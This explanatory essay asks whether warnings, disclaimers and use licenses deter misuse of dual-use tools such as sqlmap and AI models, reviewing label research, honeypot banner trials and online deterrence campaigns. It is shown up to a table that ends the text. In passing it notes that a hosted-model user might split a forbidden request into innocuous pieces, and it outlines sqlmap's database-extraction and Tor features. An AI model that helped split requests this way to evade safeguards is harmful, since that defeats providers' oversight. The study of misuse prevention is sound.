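# Do warnings, disclaimers and use licenses reduce misuse of dual-use tools?

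## What restrictions can be attached to a tool, and how they might work

A dual-use tool has ordinary functions that serve both legitimate and harmful ends. A company can use a password-guessing program to check its own logins, and a thief can use it to break into somebody else's. Many AI models are also dual-use, since a model that helps a programmer find a security flaw can help an intruder find it too. Developers often attach text to such tools, such as a warning on the screen, a statement that the developer accepts no responsibility, or a license that forbids certain uses. The text might change what people do with the tool, or it might change only who gets blamed for misuse.

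The free program sqlmap carries a notice of this kind. It finds and exploits SQL injection flaws, website faults that let an outsider send commands to the site's database. According to the *sqlmap* documentation page of Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testers, someone who finds such a flaw can copy whole database tables, list users' password hashes (scrambled passwords) and read files on the server.

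In May 2011 Miroslav Stampar, one of sqlmap's developers, wrote to its mailing list that the situation seemed "out of control (latest headlines)" and proposed a disclaimer. In *Legal disclaimer*, a user, Chris O. (2011), liked the idea, corrected "mutual consistency" in the draft to "mutual consent", and doubted that anyone would hold Stampar responsible with or without the disclaimer. The notice stayed, but its wording became firmer. The draft said that an attack without consent "can be considered as an illegal activity", while the version in Kali's documentation reads "Usage of sqlmap for attacking targets without prior mutual consent is illegal." The notice then makes users responsible for obeying the law and disclaims the developers' liability. Kali's sample run shows no request for agreement between the notice and the first connection to the target.

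A student who thought it was fine to practice on any public website might learn something from those lines, but someone who had already picked a victim would not. That person would also have little to fear from the developers, who cannot see what the program does on a user's machine and have no account to close.

Both defenders and attackers use sqlmap. In CISA's *sqlmap*, the US cybersecurity agency lists the program as a resource and adds its own caution that the tool "may be used for malicious purpose". MITRE ATT&CK's *sqlmap* (2018), an entry in a public catalogue of intruders' methods, names two hacking groups that use it, Ajax Security Team and APT41. Dark Reading, a security news site, reported on another group, GambleForce, whose server held only publicly available tools, including sqlmap. The program presumably displayed its notice to these groups too.

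### Kinds of text, and where the tool runs

Misuse here means use that harms others and that the developer forbids or the law prohibits. A company that breaks a "research only" clause without hurting anyone has breached the license but has not misused the tool.

A warning is a message about a hazard, a rule or a penalty that the user sees before or during use. The first sentence of sqlmap's notice is a warning. Defenders can also put a warning on the target of an attack. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department catalogue of crime-prevention programs, reproduces a banner that researchers showed to people who had just broken into a computer: "This system is under continuous surveillance. All user activity is being monitored and recorded." A disclaimer is a developer's statement denying responsibility for what users do. Sqlmap's notice ends with one: "Developers assume no liability and are not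 responsible for any misuse or damage".

A use restriction is a clause in a license or contract that forbids named uses. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, compared the clauses in several AI licenses. One of them, in a license for code-writing models called CodeML OpenRAIL, rules out generating or spreading malware. The most common open-source licenses, such as MIT and Apache, do not restrict use at all. (AI licenses that do restrict use go by the broad name of responsible AI licenses. Some add other limits, such as research use only, while the OpenRAIL family lets anyone use, adapt and share the model as long as the use restrictions travel with every copy.)

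An acceptable-use policy lists the uses a provider forbids and binds customers through the provider's terms of service or license. McDuff and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's policy in 2024, which prohibited generating content for electoral campaigns.

Some requests attached to tools fit none of these categories. Hydra's developers ask people not to use the password-guessing program for illegal purposes, or in military or secret service organizations. In the help text that HydraPWK reproduces, they add that this is "a wish and non-binding" because, they say, most such people do not care about laws and ethics anyway. Hydra's license, the AGPL, forbids none of those uses.

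How well a developer can enforce restrictions on an AI model depends largely on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the provider's machines, so the provider can see requests and close accounts. An open-weight model is one whose parameters people can download and run on their own machines. The language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion were released this way, each under a license with use restrictions. Developers who release an open-weight model are in much the same position as sqlmap's developers. Their license may forbid a use, but they can't see what people do with the model after downloading it.

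### Five ways the text could matter

The simplest possibility is that people learn a rule they did not know, as a visitor from out of town does from a "No Parking" sign. This can work only on readers who did not know the rule and would rather comply.

Text can also affect people who already know the rule, by signaling a norm and making it harder to ignore. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes crime-prevention guides for police, classifies this as "remove excuses". Its examples include posted instructions and the signature on a customs declaration. A traveler who signs probably knew the rule already, but now has to lie in writing to break it. Hydra's wish could have this effect at most.

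Restrictions might also work through deterrence, a reduction in wrongdoing caused by the fear of being caught or punished. Tyler (2024) separates three things that might contribute to deterrence: how likely punishment is, how quickly it comes and how severe it is. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the US Justice Department's research institute, describes the certainty of being caught as a far stronger deterrent than the punishment itself.

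By that standard sqlmap's notice is weak. A reader could infer a penalty from the word "illegal", but the notice doesn't indicate whether anyone is watching. The surveillance banner warns of monitoring but mentions no penalty. CrimeSolutions also gives a longer banner that covers both, warning of criminal and civil penalties and stating that the institution may give evidence to law enforcement. Whether any of these warnings frightens people depends on whether they believe it and whether they had already assumed as much.

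Warnings, disclaimers and licenses can teach users a rule, make them feel bound by a norm or make them fear punishment only if users read them. This is a problem for tools that people run from scripts. Sqlmap, for example, has an option to run without asking for input, and a script can print a legal notice when nobody is there to read it.

A license or policy can also give the developer a legal or contractual ground to act when its terms are broken, even if nobody has read it closely. A provider can close an account, and a licensor can withdraw permission or sue. These measures require someone to notice the breach, identify who is responsible and decide that acting is worth the trouble. Without enforcement, a clause may still inform people or signal a norm.

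Text can also move blame or liability from the developer to the user, and it can do this without changing the number of attacks. This was close to Stampar's stated purpose in 2011, when the proposed message was that users are grown-ups responsible for what they do with sqlmap. Hill (2024) describes an extreme version in *How Cybercriminals Attempt To Dodge Prosecution With Legal Disclaimers*, a post on a security company's blog. Malware sellers on crime forums label their goods as being for "educational purposes and penetration testing only", but they would lose customers if the disclaimer put criminal buyers off.

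These effects can reinforce one another. When a provider closes accounts and other users hear about it, its policy becomes a more believable threat. Similarly, a disclaimer that transfers liability to users can deter them by making them fear that they, rather than the provider, will end up in court.

### Who has to be reached

People who misuse a tool fall roughly into three groups. Some do it unknowingly, like a junior tester who runs sqlmap on a server that actually belongs to the client's supplier. Some are tempted, like a student with a grudge against a school and some free time. Others have committed themselves to harm before they look for a tool.

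In *Identifying "Deterrable" Offenders*, Pogarsky (2002) gave university students a drunk-driving scenario and similarly sorted them into "acute conformists", the "deterrable" and the "incorrigible". There is no separate category for people who do not know the rule, perhaps because few students are unaware that drunk driving is a crime. Ignorance is more plausible with software licenses and computer-intrusion law, and a warning is best suited to people who would obey the rule if they knew about it.

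| What the text might do | Unknowing misusers | Tempted users | Users committed to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform them of a rule | Yes, and this may be enough | A little: ignorance stops being an excuse | No |
| Signal a norm | Yes, once they know the rule | Yes, if they care what others expect | Unlikely |
| Raise the perceived chance of punishment | Seldom needed | Yes, if they believe someone is watching | Perhaps, though they may only take more care |
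| Give the developer a ground to act | Yes: a suspended account is also a way to learn the rule | Yes, partly by making the threat believable | Yes, where the developer can cut off access |
| Move blame or liability | No change in what they do | No change unless they fear the liability | No change |

The right-hand column offers little against people committed to harm. The main hope is to take the tool away from them, which is not always possible. A provider can cut off access to a hosted model, at least until the user opens another account, but taking back a downloaded file is close to hopeless. Selling the tool under a commercial license does not fully solve the problem either. MITRE D3FEND, a companion catalogue to ATT&CK, notes that intruders buy or steal licenses and crack trial versions, and it mentions Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for simulating attacks.

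The same person can belong to different groups at different times. An unknowing tester who reads the notice and carries on now belongs to a different group, and a student who would never attack a hospital may be willing to attack a rival's gaming server. The size of a group is also a poor guide to how much harm it does. If a few committed people cause most of the damage, a developer could write text that deters nearly every other misuser without preventing most of the damage.

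### People who adapt instead of stopping

Deterrence can lead people to limit a crime without giving it up. *Restrictive Deterrence in Drug Offenses* (Guan and Lo, 2021) sets out the criminologist Jack Gibbs's distinction between absolute and restrictive deterrence. Under absolute deterrence, a person refrains from a type of crime because of the perceived risk of punishment. Under restrictive deterrence, someone who has already committed the crime at least once continues but limits what they do in order to lower that risk.

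Offenders may limit themselves by offending less often or by offending more carefully. Another criminologist, Bruce Jacobs, added the second form after studying drug dealers. Guan and Lo give the examples of a dealer who hides the handover inside an elaborate handshake and one who sells cannabis rather than heroin because the penalty is lighter.

A warning might lead some attackers to hide their activity rather than stop. Kali Linux's documentation for sqlmap lists options for sending traffic through a proxy or the anonymity network Tor, and for checking that Tor is working properly. Testers can have honest reasons for using these options, but an attacker who took the tool's legal notice seriously might also turn them on. Similarly, someone using a hosted model might split a forbidden request into pieces that each look harmless. Victims gain if there are fewer attacks, but they may end up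 worse off if attacks are just as frequent and harder to trace.

Displacement occurs when misuse moves to another tool, place or method instead of falling. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* lists five forms: changes in the time, place, target, tactics or type of offense. Displacement overlaps with restrictive deterrence. *Advancing restrictive deterrence* (Moeller, Copes and Hochstetler, 2016) counts shifts in time, place and tactics as part of restrictive deterrence. But displacement does not require fear. If a provider closes a user's account, the user may go elsewhere without being any more afraid than before.

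How much displacement matters depends on where people go. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing calls displacement "benign" when the crime that moves does less harm than the original. In its example, a target area has 100 fewer crimes and a neighboring area has 50 more, for a net reduction of 50. Displacement is "malign" when it makes matters worse. Someone who loses access to a capable hosted model and settles for a much weaker one is probably a benign case. Someone who switches to an equally capable open-weight model, where no provider sees the requests, could be a malign one. The center also describes the opposite effect, in which crime falls in places the measure didn't target, so a developer should not assume that every blocked user will turn up somewhere else.

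Account bans are easy to count, but the counts are hard to interpret. A provider that bans more accounts this year than last may have stricter enforcement, better detection, more misuse, or the same few people signing up repeatedly. A falling count may mean that misusers have quit or that they have learned to hide. The count also cannot include people who decided against misuse after reading the policy, even though the policy is meant to deter them. Measuring the effect of the terms would require comparing misuse with and without them, including misuse that moved to other tools.

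An absence of complaints is weak evidence that a tool is not being misused. Even for ordinary crime, victim surveys show that US law enforcement learns of fewer than half of offenses, according to an EBSCO reference article. A company whose database is stolen with sqlmap may not find out for months, may never learn which program the thief used, and has little reason to tell the program's developers if it does.

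## Writing a warning: what research on product labels and notices shows

A warning can change what someone does only if that person notices it, reads it, understands it, remembers it at the right moment, believes it and decides to act on it. *Communicating Risks and Benefits*, a guide to explaining risks, reproduces a 2006 diagram of these stages by M. Wogalter. The diagram splits noticing into two steps, because people have to switch their attention to the warning and then keep it there long enough to take it in.

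Nearly all the evidence on these stages comes from warnings on drinks, cigarettes and household products, and in web browsers. Someone writing a notice for a hacking tool or an AI model can still learn a good deal from it, but the people who see that notice may have very different motives from those who see warnings on consumer products.

### Where people drop out

Almost nobody reads software license terms. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies. They found that only one or two of every 1,000 retail software shoppers opened the license agreement, and that most of those who did read only a small portion. *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* describes how the company PC Pitstop hid an offer in its license of possible payment to anyone who read that far and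 got in touch. A user claimed the $1,000 prize four months later.

Making the terms easier to find doesn't help much. Marotta-Wurgler, in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, used records of shoppers' clicks and found that a more prominent license agreement had little effect on how many people read it. The few who did read it were just as likely to buy the product when the terms were one-sided. An acceptable-use policy behind a link is probably in the same position, at least with individual users. (A company's lawyers may well read an AI license closely before the company adopts a model.)

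*Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) reports four studies of consumers who had been deceived into signing a contract. Clauses they had skipped when signing still harmed them once they discovered the deception.

People notice a warning that fills the screen, but they may still misunderstand it. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, rewrote the warning that Google's Chrome browser shows when a connection to a website may not be private. They cut the technical terms, shortened the text and aimed for roughly a sixth-grade reading level. They then asked people whether ignoring the warning while checking email might give the computer malware or let a hacker read the email. The share who correctly chose the hacker rose from 37.7% with the old text to 49.2% with the new text, which is about what random guessing would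 produce.

Some people understand a warning but don't believe it. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analyzed more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox users saw in the spring and early summer of 2013. The share of people who clicked past Chrome's malware warning varied by week, from 11.2% to 24.9%. Akhawe and Felt suspect this is partly because Chrome warns about the whole page when a well-known site loads an advertisement from a malicious address, and visitors who trust the site may not believe the warning.

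Complying with a warning usually gets in the way of a goal, so even people who believe the warning weigh the lost goal or extra effort against the danger, according to *Why Warnings Fail* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2004). Many do comply when the warning interrupts them. Akhawe and Felt found that users clicked past only 7–23% of malware and phishing warnings in Firefox and Chrome, though they clicked past 33% of Firefox's connection warnings and 70% of Chrome's.

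### From no measurable effect to a modest one

An early review, published in 1984 and covering about 400 articles, found no scientific evidence that on-product warning labels measurably increased the safety of any product. It also reported some evidence that such labels had no measurable effect on behavior.

Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies statistically, are more encouraging. They mostly measure attention, beliefs and behavior rather than accidents, though, so they don't directly overturn the 1984 conclusion about safety. The broadest one here is by Purmehdi, Legoux and colleagues (2017). In *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers*, they collected 243 effect sizes from 66 articles and separated labels that urge people to cut down or stop from labels that explain how to use a product safely. They reported the effects as correlations:

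| Outcome | Labels urging people to cut down or stop | Labels on safe use |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | .32 | .35 |
| Comprehension | .37 | .29 |
| Recall | .31 | .32 |
| Judgment | .22 | .21 |
| Behavior | .18 | .39 |

A correlation of 0 means that two things are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they move together perfectly. Suppose that half the people in a study see a label and that half of all participants behave safely. A correlation of .18 would then mean that 59% of those who saw the label behaved safely, compared with 41% of those who did not. With a correlation of .39, the figures would be about 70% and 30%. The gap would be narrower if nearly everyone, or hardly anyone, behaved safely to begin with.

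The rows do not track one group of people through the stages, so comprehension can have a higher correlation than attention in the first column even though nobody can understand a label without noticing it. The useful comparison is between the two figures for behavior. A safe-use label lets people do what they bought the product for, such as unblocking a drain, provided they wear gloves. A label urging someone to stop smoking asks them to give up the pleasure itself. Compliance is weaker with the second kind of label, even though the two kinds do about equally well on judgment.

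Purmehdi and colleagues also found that labels had stronger effects when a wider communication campaign had prepared people for them (.49), and that social influence played a sizable role (.33). How often people saw the label mattered less (.12). Tool developers might therefore do better to teach the rule in tutorials and courses, with the notice as a reminder, than to print the notice more often.

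### What people say they will do

Many studies of warnings measure what people say they would choose. This is cheaper than watching them choose, and it probably flatters the warning.

*Sugary drink warnings* (Grummon and Hall, 2020) pooled 23 experiments with 16,241 people. Warnings reduced hypothetical purchases of sugary drinks by a *d* of 0.32 and actual purchases or selections by a *d* of 0.17, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If purchases follow a bell curve and warnings have no effect, the average person who saw a warning would buy as much as someone at the 50th percentile of those who saw none. The measured effects put that person at about the 37th percentile for hypothetical purchases and the 43rd for actual purchases or selections.

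Only four of the experiments, with 1,407 people, measured real choices of drinks, and the margins of error around the two figures overlap, so we can't conclude that real effects are always half of stated ones. But warnings had much larger effects on what comes before a choice: whether people noticed the label (0.83), their negative emotions (0.69) and how much they thought about health (0.65). If a developer asks test users whether they noticed a notice and found it worrying, the answers could be very encouraging even if the notice does little to change behavior.

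Laboratory studies can also mislead, sometimes by overstating how often people ignore warnings. Akhawe and Felt describe a 2009 survey by Sunshine and colleagues in which fewer than half of 409 respondents said they would continue past a browser's connection warning. When the same researchers tested 100 people in a laboratory, between 55% and 100% continued, depending on the browser and the website. In ordinary use, people continued past only a third of warnings in a later version of Firefox. When the laboratory study was repeated, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

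*Impact of health warning labels on selection and consumption of food* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2020) found that people were 26% less likely to choose a food or alcohol product when it carried a health warning. Every experiment took place online or in a laboratory and measured the outcome immediately after a single exposure, so the effect still needs to be tested in real settings and over longer periods. UNC Hussman's *E-cigarette warnings lower vaping interest and raise quit intentions* describes a meta-analysis with 22,549 participants. The warnings had no pictures, which makes the result encouraging for anyone limited to plain text, but it concerns interest and intentions rather than behavior.

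### Seeing the same warning again

A student who runs a testing tool every day for a term might see its legal notice hundreds of times. People respond less and less to something they see repeatedly, a process called habituation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains and found that activity in the visual processing centers fell sharply after only the second exposure to a warning and kept falling with further exposures.

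Data from ordinary browsing are consistent with this. The most common connection error in Chrome was a certificate (a website's proof of identity) from an issuer that the browser did not trust. Akhawe and Felt found that users clicked past 81.8% of warnings about this error, compared with 57.4% of warnings about expired certificates, which were much rarer. About half of the click-throughs came within 1.7 seconds for the common error and within 2.7 seconds for expired certificates.

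Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue. I would treat the evidence as suggestive, since the errors differ in other ways. An expired certificate can surprise someone whose favorite website worked last week, whereas an untrusted issuer triggers a warning from the first visit.

People don't necessarily become habituated to warnings they rarely see. After Chrome adopted the redesigned warning, users heeded 62% of connection warnings, and several months later they still heeded 61%. Felt and colleagues note that most users saw no more than one such warning a month.

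There is much less evidence on whether people learn anything lasting from security warnings. *Cybersecurity Warnings as Safety-Relevant Learning Mechanisms* (Chiantera, Arciulo and Di Nocera, 2026) found 17 studies that met its criteria, and none tested whether the effects persisted or carried over to new situations. The search was deliberately narrow, but the gap matters because a developer would like a student who heeds a notice in one tool to remember the rule in another tool that has no notice.

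Too many warnings across different products can also do harm. *Don't look here* (2018) reports 10 experiments that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority ran with two universities, using social media posts that advertised products such as car insurance, pensions and payday loans. The researchers compared posts that carried risk warnings with posts whose warnings appeared only on the product's webpage. With warnings on the posts, people shopped around less and understood the risks less well. In the last two experiments, the researchers gave each participant needs that only one type of product suited, and warnings on the posts made participants 7–14% less likely to choose it.

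The FCA's two explanations are that too many warnings might make every option look bad, or might make all the options look alike. The second effect would be a problem for security tools. If a harmless network scanner and a program that takes over servers carry the same stern warning, a beginner can't tell from it which one requires caution.

### Design choices that help

A warning's placement is easy to get right. Pobojewski's *Product warning labels* describes experiments in which the engineer J. Paul Frantz watched how 80 undergraduates used product labels. Frantz concluded that separating warnings from the directions for use makes people more likely to filter the warnings out. By that logic, a rule about permission belongs in the command examples that beginners copy, next to the line where they type the target's address, rather than on a separate legal page.

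A warning presumably works best just before the risky step, when the person knows what it is about and can still stop. *On-product Warnings as Reminders* (Smith, 2010) found support for the idea that a warning on the product itself can increase compliance even among people who already know about the hazard. The financial experiments suggest that a warning can also come too early, since warnings did worse on the first advertisement than on the product's page alone.

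Specific warnings tend to work better than general ones. Smith found greater compliance with an explicit warning in a standard US format than with a general one, regardless of what was in the product's manual. In the sugary-drink experiments, warnings that named a health effect reduced hypothetical purchases about twice as much as warnings that stated only that a drink was high in something (*d* of 0.35 against 0.18). But specific warnings tend to be longer, and people skip long text. Occupational Health & Safety recommends brevity, with more detail for novices than for experienced users, who may need only a reminder. It also advises against all-capital warnings because they are hard to read.

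Making the safe choice easy can matter far more than a warning's wording. Felt and colleagues randomly assigned users of Chrome's test versions to different warnings for a month. With the original text and design, users heeded 30.9% of warnings. New text in the old design raised this to 32.1%. When the researchers also gave the safe option a bright blue button and moved the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced", the figure rose to 58.3%. A yellow background, which the team had expected to help, did slightly worse than a gray one.

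The evidence on adding extra steps is mixed. Earlier research cited by Felt and colleagues found a benefit of 2–15%, depending on how complicated the steps were. However, Akhawe and Felt found that 84% of Firefox users who had made the first two clicks needed to get past a connection warning also made the third. People seem to decide once to proceed and then click through the remaining steps.

Changing a warning's appearance slows habituation, as the brain scans also showed, but showing it less often is simpler. *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* proposes a similar approach for contracts. Sellers would have to put unexpected, unfavorable terms in a standard warning box, with the most important first, and keep everything else out of it. A model provider could likewise show users the two or three rules they are likely to get wrong, rather than all thirty.

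These findings suggest a very different notice for sqlmap from the current one. The program could pause when a user first enters a new target, display the address, and ask whether the target's owner has agreed to the test, with "stop" as the default answer. It would not ask again on later runs against the same target. This is a guess based on research on other kinds of warning, and the pause would break automated scripts unless the developers also provided a way to turn it off.

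### When the danger is to someone else

Most product labels have a large advantage over a notice on a hacking tool because their reader is the person who would be harmed. Someone who heeds a browser warning protects their own email, and someone who puts down a sugary drink protects their own teeth. Misusing a hacking tool harms someone else, and the person reading the notice may want to cause that harm.

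How well the research transfers therefore depends on who is reading the warning. A junior tester who has typed in the wrong company's address resembles the reader of a safe-use label, because the tester wants to do the job properly and checking the address takes a minute. A student who wants to get into the school's grading system would have to abandon the whole plan to comply, so the warning is more like one that tells smokers to quit. The weaker correlation of .18 probably overstates the warning's effect on this student, because smokers at least stand to gain from quitting.

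Specific warnings could backfire with readers who want the forbidden result. The advice for household chemicals is to spell out the danger, but a notice saying that a program can copy an entire customer database also advertises the program to people who want to steal one. It seems better to be specific about the rule ("get the owner's written permission") and leave the capabilities to the documentation.

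Technically skilled people may also be less likely to heed warnings. In Firefox, Linux users clicked past 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. People running Chrome's nightly test version clicked past 54.8% of malware warnings, more than twice the rate for the standard version. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may be more confident or more curious, or may feel patronized. The pattern did not hold for every warning, and the researchers did not measure skill directly, but people who use Linux and experimental software resemble sqlmap's audience.

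Google achieved the large gain in Chrome by making it awkward to continue past the warning, which it could do because it controls the browser's interface. The provider of a hosted model could do the same, but anyone who downloads an open-source tool or an open-weight model can remove the warning.

A notice that threatens punishment can still give such readers a selfish reason to stop, and researchers have tested these threats on real intruders.

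## Warning people who are about to break the law

Researchers can test threats on real intruders without seeking them out, because intruders constantly scan the internet for badly protected computers. In 2011 the criminologist David Maimon and colleagues set up decoy computers, called honeypots, at a large US university and waited for break-ins.

Each decoy rejected a preset number of password guesses and then accepted one as if it were correct. The intruder could then return to that machine for 30 days. Some decoys showed a warning at every login and others showed none. Software recorded the visits.

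### Banners on decoy computers

The long banner, which threatens criminal and civil penalties, shortened intruders' visits but did not make them leave at once or come back less often. *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2013) reports this result from two experiments. In the smaller one, according to CrimeSolutions, the 42 decoy computers with a banner recorded 520 intrusions (about 12 each) and the 44 without one recorded 451 (about 10 each), a difference that chance could explain. The larger experiment, with 502 decoys and 3,768 intrusions, had the same pattern.

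Two later papers looked at what intruders did once inside. In 2013 Wilson and colleagues ran 660 decoys, about half with the short surveillance banner. The banner made no significant difference to whether intruders typed any commands on their first visit or whether they returned. Testa and colleagues (2017) found that a warning made no significant difference to whether intruders looked through a decoy's folders or changed its file permissions. Their experiment had the same number of decoys (502), the same number of internet addresses and the same six-month run as Maimon's larger experiment. Testa's and Maimon's papers probably describe the same machines, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

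CrimeSolutions rates the banners "Ineffective" and calls their effect on the duration of intrusions small. The researchers timed the intrusions but did not measure the damage, so it is unclear whether shorter intrusions help the computer's owner. An intruder who hurries may take just as much.

Small samples do not explain these results. Wilson's team had 324 decoys with a banner and 336 without, so the margin of error on a yes-or-no outcome is at most about 8 percentage points. If the banner had changed what a quarter of all intruders did, the difference would have been clear.

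A more serious doubt is whether the intruders were people. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) note in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* that critics have faulted the banner experiments for failing to distinguish humans from bots, which threats cannot deter. In Wilson's study, 55% of the 2,942 intrusions involved no typed commands. A program that tests passwords and moves on would behave this way, although a cautious person might too. If only a third of the intruders were human and the banner changed the behavior of a quarter of those, the overall difference would be about 8 percentage points, which the study could easily have missed. The trials are therefore good evidence that a banner does little to help the owner of a computer under attack, but weaker evidence that human intruders ignore threats.

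Some evidence also suggests that some intruders respond to a banner by covering their tracks, for example by deleting files or erasing the record of their commands. Maimon's *Evidence Based Cyber Security Suggestions and Recommendations for Building Cyber Resiliency* reports an experiment in which, in a group of 190 decoys, intruders did this on 57% of the machines with neither a banner nor surveillance software, 72% of those with a banner and 78% of those with both. Maimon describes track-covering as 2.67 times more likely with both, but that figure is a ratio of odds (78:22 against 57:43). The share of machines rose by a factor of only about 1.4. Maimon also reports a comparison in which decoys with and without banners did not differ significantly, so the result needs repeating.

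A much larger difference came from a change that involved no warning text. On 251 decoys, Maimon's team varied which users appeared to be logged in already:

| Who appeared to be logged in | Average number of intrusions per decoy |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 18.5 |
| One ordinary user | 23.8 |
| Ten ordinary users | 26.7 |
| One administrator | 4.3 |
| One administrator and nine ordinary users | 4.4 |

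A plausible explanation for the 77% drop is that an administrator can notice an intruder and throw them out, whereas a banner is only a claim that someone is watching. But an attack program might also leave automatically when it detects an administrator, so the drop doesn't prove that anyone was afraid.

### Warnings on the way to a fake website

CrimeSolutions rates another set of online warnings "Effective". Jeremy Prichard, an Australian professor of criminal law, and colleagues wanted to know whether warnings could keep people away from sexual material involving children. They could not lawfully or ethically offer such material, so they used a stand-in.

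The researchers built a working fitness website and advertised it on social media to young Australian men. The site carried an advertisement for a fake "barely legal" pornography site, which purported to show women just over 18. The researchers randomly sent men who clicked on the advertisement either straight to the fake site's landing page or to a full-screen warning first. One warning read "Viewing this material may be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest." The researchers then counted how many men clicked "enter" on the landing page, which led to a message about routine maintenance.

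In a second trial, the fake site offered free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. The warning stated that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime, and it carried the endorsement of Australia's online safety regulator. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* also gives the result for a third group, whose warning came with an animation of a man who uploads an image and is then arrested.

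| Warning | Entered without it | Entered after it | Absolute reduction, with rough 95% interval | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest warning (2021 paper) | 73% of 100 | 48% of 99 | 25 points (12 to 38) | 34% |
| Text about the crime (2022 paper) | 60% of 102 | 43% of 177 | 17 points (5 to 29) | 28% |
| The same text with an animation (2022 paper) | 60% of 102 | 38% of 249 | 22 points (11 to 33) | 37% |

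The absolute reduction is the difference between the two percentages, and the relative reduction divides that difference by the rate without a warning. In the first row, 25 divided by 73 gives 34%. The interval comes from the standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance from one sample to another:

√(0.73 × 0.27 / 100 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 99) ≈ 0.067, or 6.7 points

The interval of about two standard errors on either side of 25 runs from 12 to 38 points. None of the three intervals includes zero, so the warnings very probably had an effect, but it could be modest or very large. The animation's advantage over plain text is 5 points, which is within the margin of error.

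A warning may not need to threaten people to deter them. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) compared a deterrent warning with therapeutic messages like those charities use to encourage people to seek anonymous help. About three quarters of the men who saw no message tried to enter the site. The published odds ratios imply that about 35% did so after the deterrent warning with a picture, 40% after a therapeutic message and 47% after a therapeutic message with a picture.

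Those figures fit a control group of 100 men of whom 73% entered, the same as in the 2021 paper. The researchers probably reused that control group. If so, and if those men happened to be unusually eager to enter, both papers would overstate how well the warnings worked.

I have three other reservations about this evidence. No group saw a blank page with the same buttons. Every man who got a warning therefore also got an interruption and an extra chance to leave, and the trials cannot separate the effect of the words from the effect of the pause. (The browser research suggests that extra clicks alone have a fairly small effect, but those users were trying to reach a page they wanted.)

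The men were also not very committed. They had come to a fitness site and clicked on an advertisement, rather than searching for illegal material. A warning might not work as well on someone who had spent an evening looking for it.

Finally, the researchers did not follow the men who left, and some may have gone straight to another pornography site. This matters for CrimeSolutions' "Effective" rating, which means that a program is likely to achieve its intended outcome. Here that outcome is less viewing of illegal material, but the trials measured clicks on a lawful substitute.

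### A warning on a real website

The reThink project put a similar warning on a real pornography site, Pornhub. From February 2021, people in the UK who searched for a term associated with child sexual abuse material saw a warning that directed them to Stop It Now, an anonymous support service. The project added a simple chatbot in March 2022. Together, the warning and chatbot appeared millions of times.

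Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024) found in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* that the share of these searches among the site's UK searches fell by about a fifth, from 0.101% in July 2021, when only the warning was running, to 0.080% in July 2022, when the chatbot was running too. The share was 0.088% in July 2023, when the chatbot was temporarily off.

The evaluators call this a clear deterrent effect, which I think is too strong. They had no data from before the warning began and no randomly chosen users who weren't shown it, so they can't rule out other causes of the decline. And when the chatbot came back in August 2023, the share of these searches was not significantly different from the share before the chatbot existed, although there was only a month of data.

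The behavior of individual users is also hard to interpret. Of the 2.2 million browsing sessions with at least one warning, almost 82% had exactly one warning. The evaluators call these the "desist" group. But some people would have made only one such search without the warning, and nobody knows how many. Users also complained to the chatbot that they were not getting the results they had searched for, which suggests the site blocked these searches as well as warning about them. If so, people had a reason to stop typing the same words even if the warning did not deter them. The evaluators acknowledge that some users may have gone to other websites.

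One person could also account for several sessions, because someone who returned on another device or in a private browser window would be counted again, possibly as a second person who had given up.

The evaluators identified 5,637 sessions in which people kept searching despite repeated warnings. These searches became slightly less frequent toward the end of sessions with seven or fewer warnings, but did not decline between the first and last quarters of sessions with eight or more.

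The project did bring some people to the support service. Users asked the chatbot for more information 1,656 times and visited the Stop It Now website through it 490 times, and staff identified 68 calls and chats that reThink had probably prompted. These numbers are tiny compared with the 2.8 million times the chatbot was displayed, but a few dozen people seeking help could still justify an inexpensive warning. Some callers were panicking that they would end up on a watch list or in jail, and others wanted technical support to get rid of the warning.

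The effect faded, especially after the first three months. Scanlan and colleagues suspect that the same people kept seeing the same message, and they recommend changing its appearance from time to time.

### Adverts for people shopping for an attack

A booter is a paid service that floods a target with internet traffic until ordinary users can't reach it. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20, and using the service takes almost no skill. Many customers are young people who want to disconnect an opponent from an online game. Buying an attack is illegal in most countries, but many users have believed it was legal.

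From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that appeared when young people in the UK searched for booters, which are services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee. The searchers saw a notice that such attacks are illegal. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds.

Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters*, compared attacks on UK targets with attacks on US targets, since the adverts ran only in the UK. They scaled both series to start at 100 in June 2016 and fitted straight lines to them:

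| | Slope in 2017, before the adverts | Slope while the adverts ran | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 3.2 | −0.1 | −3.3 |
| US | 5.3 | 6.8 | +1.5 |

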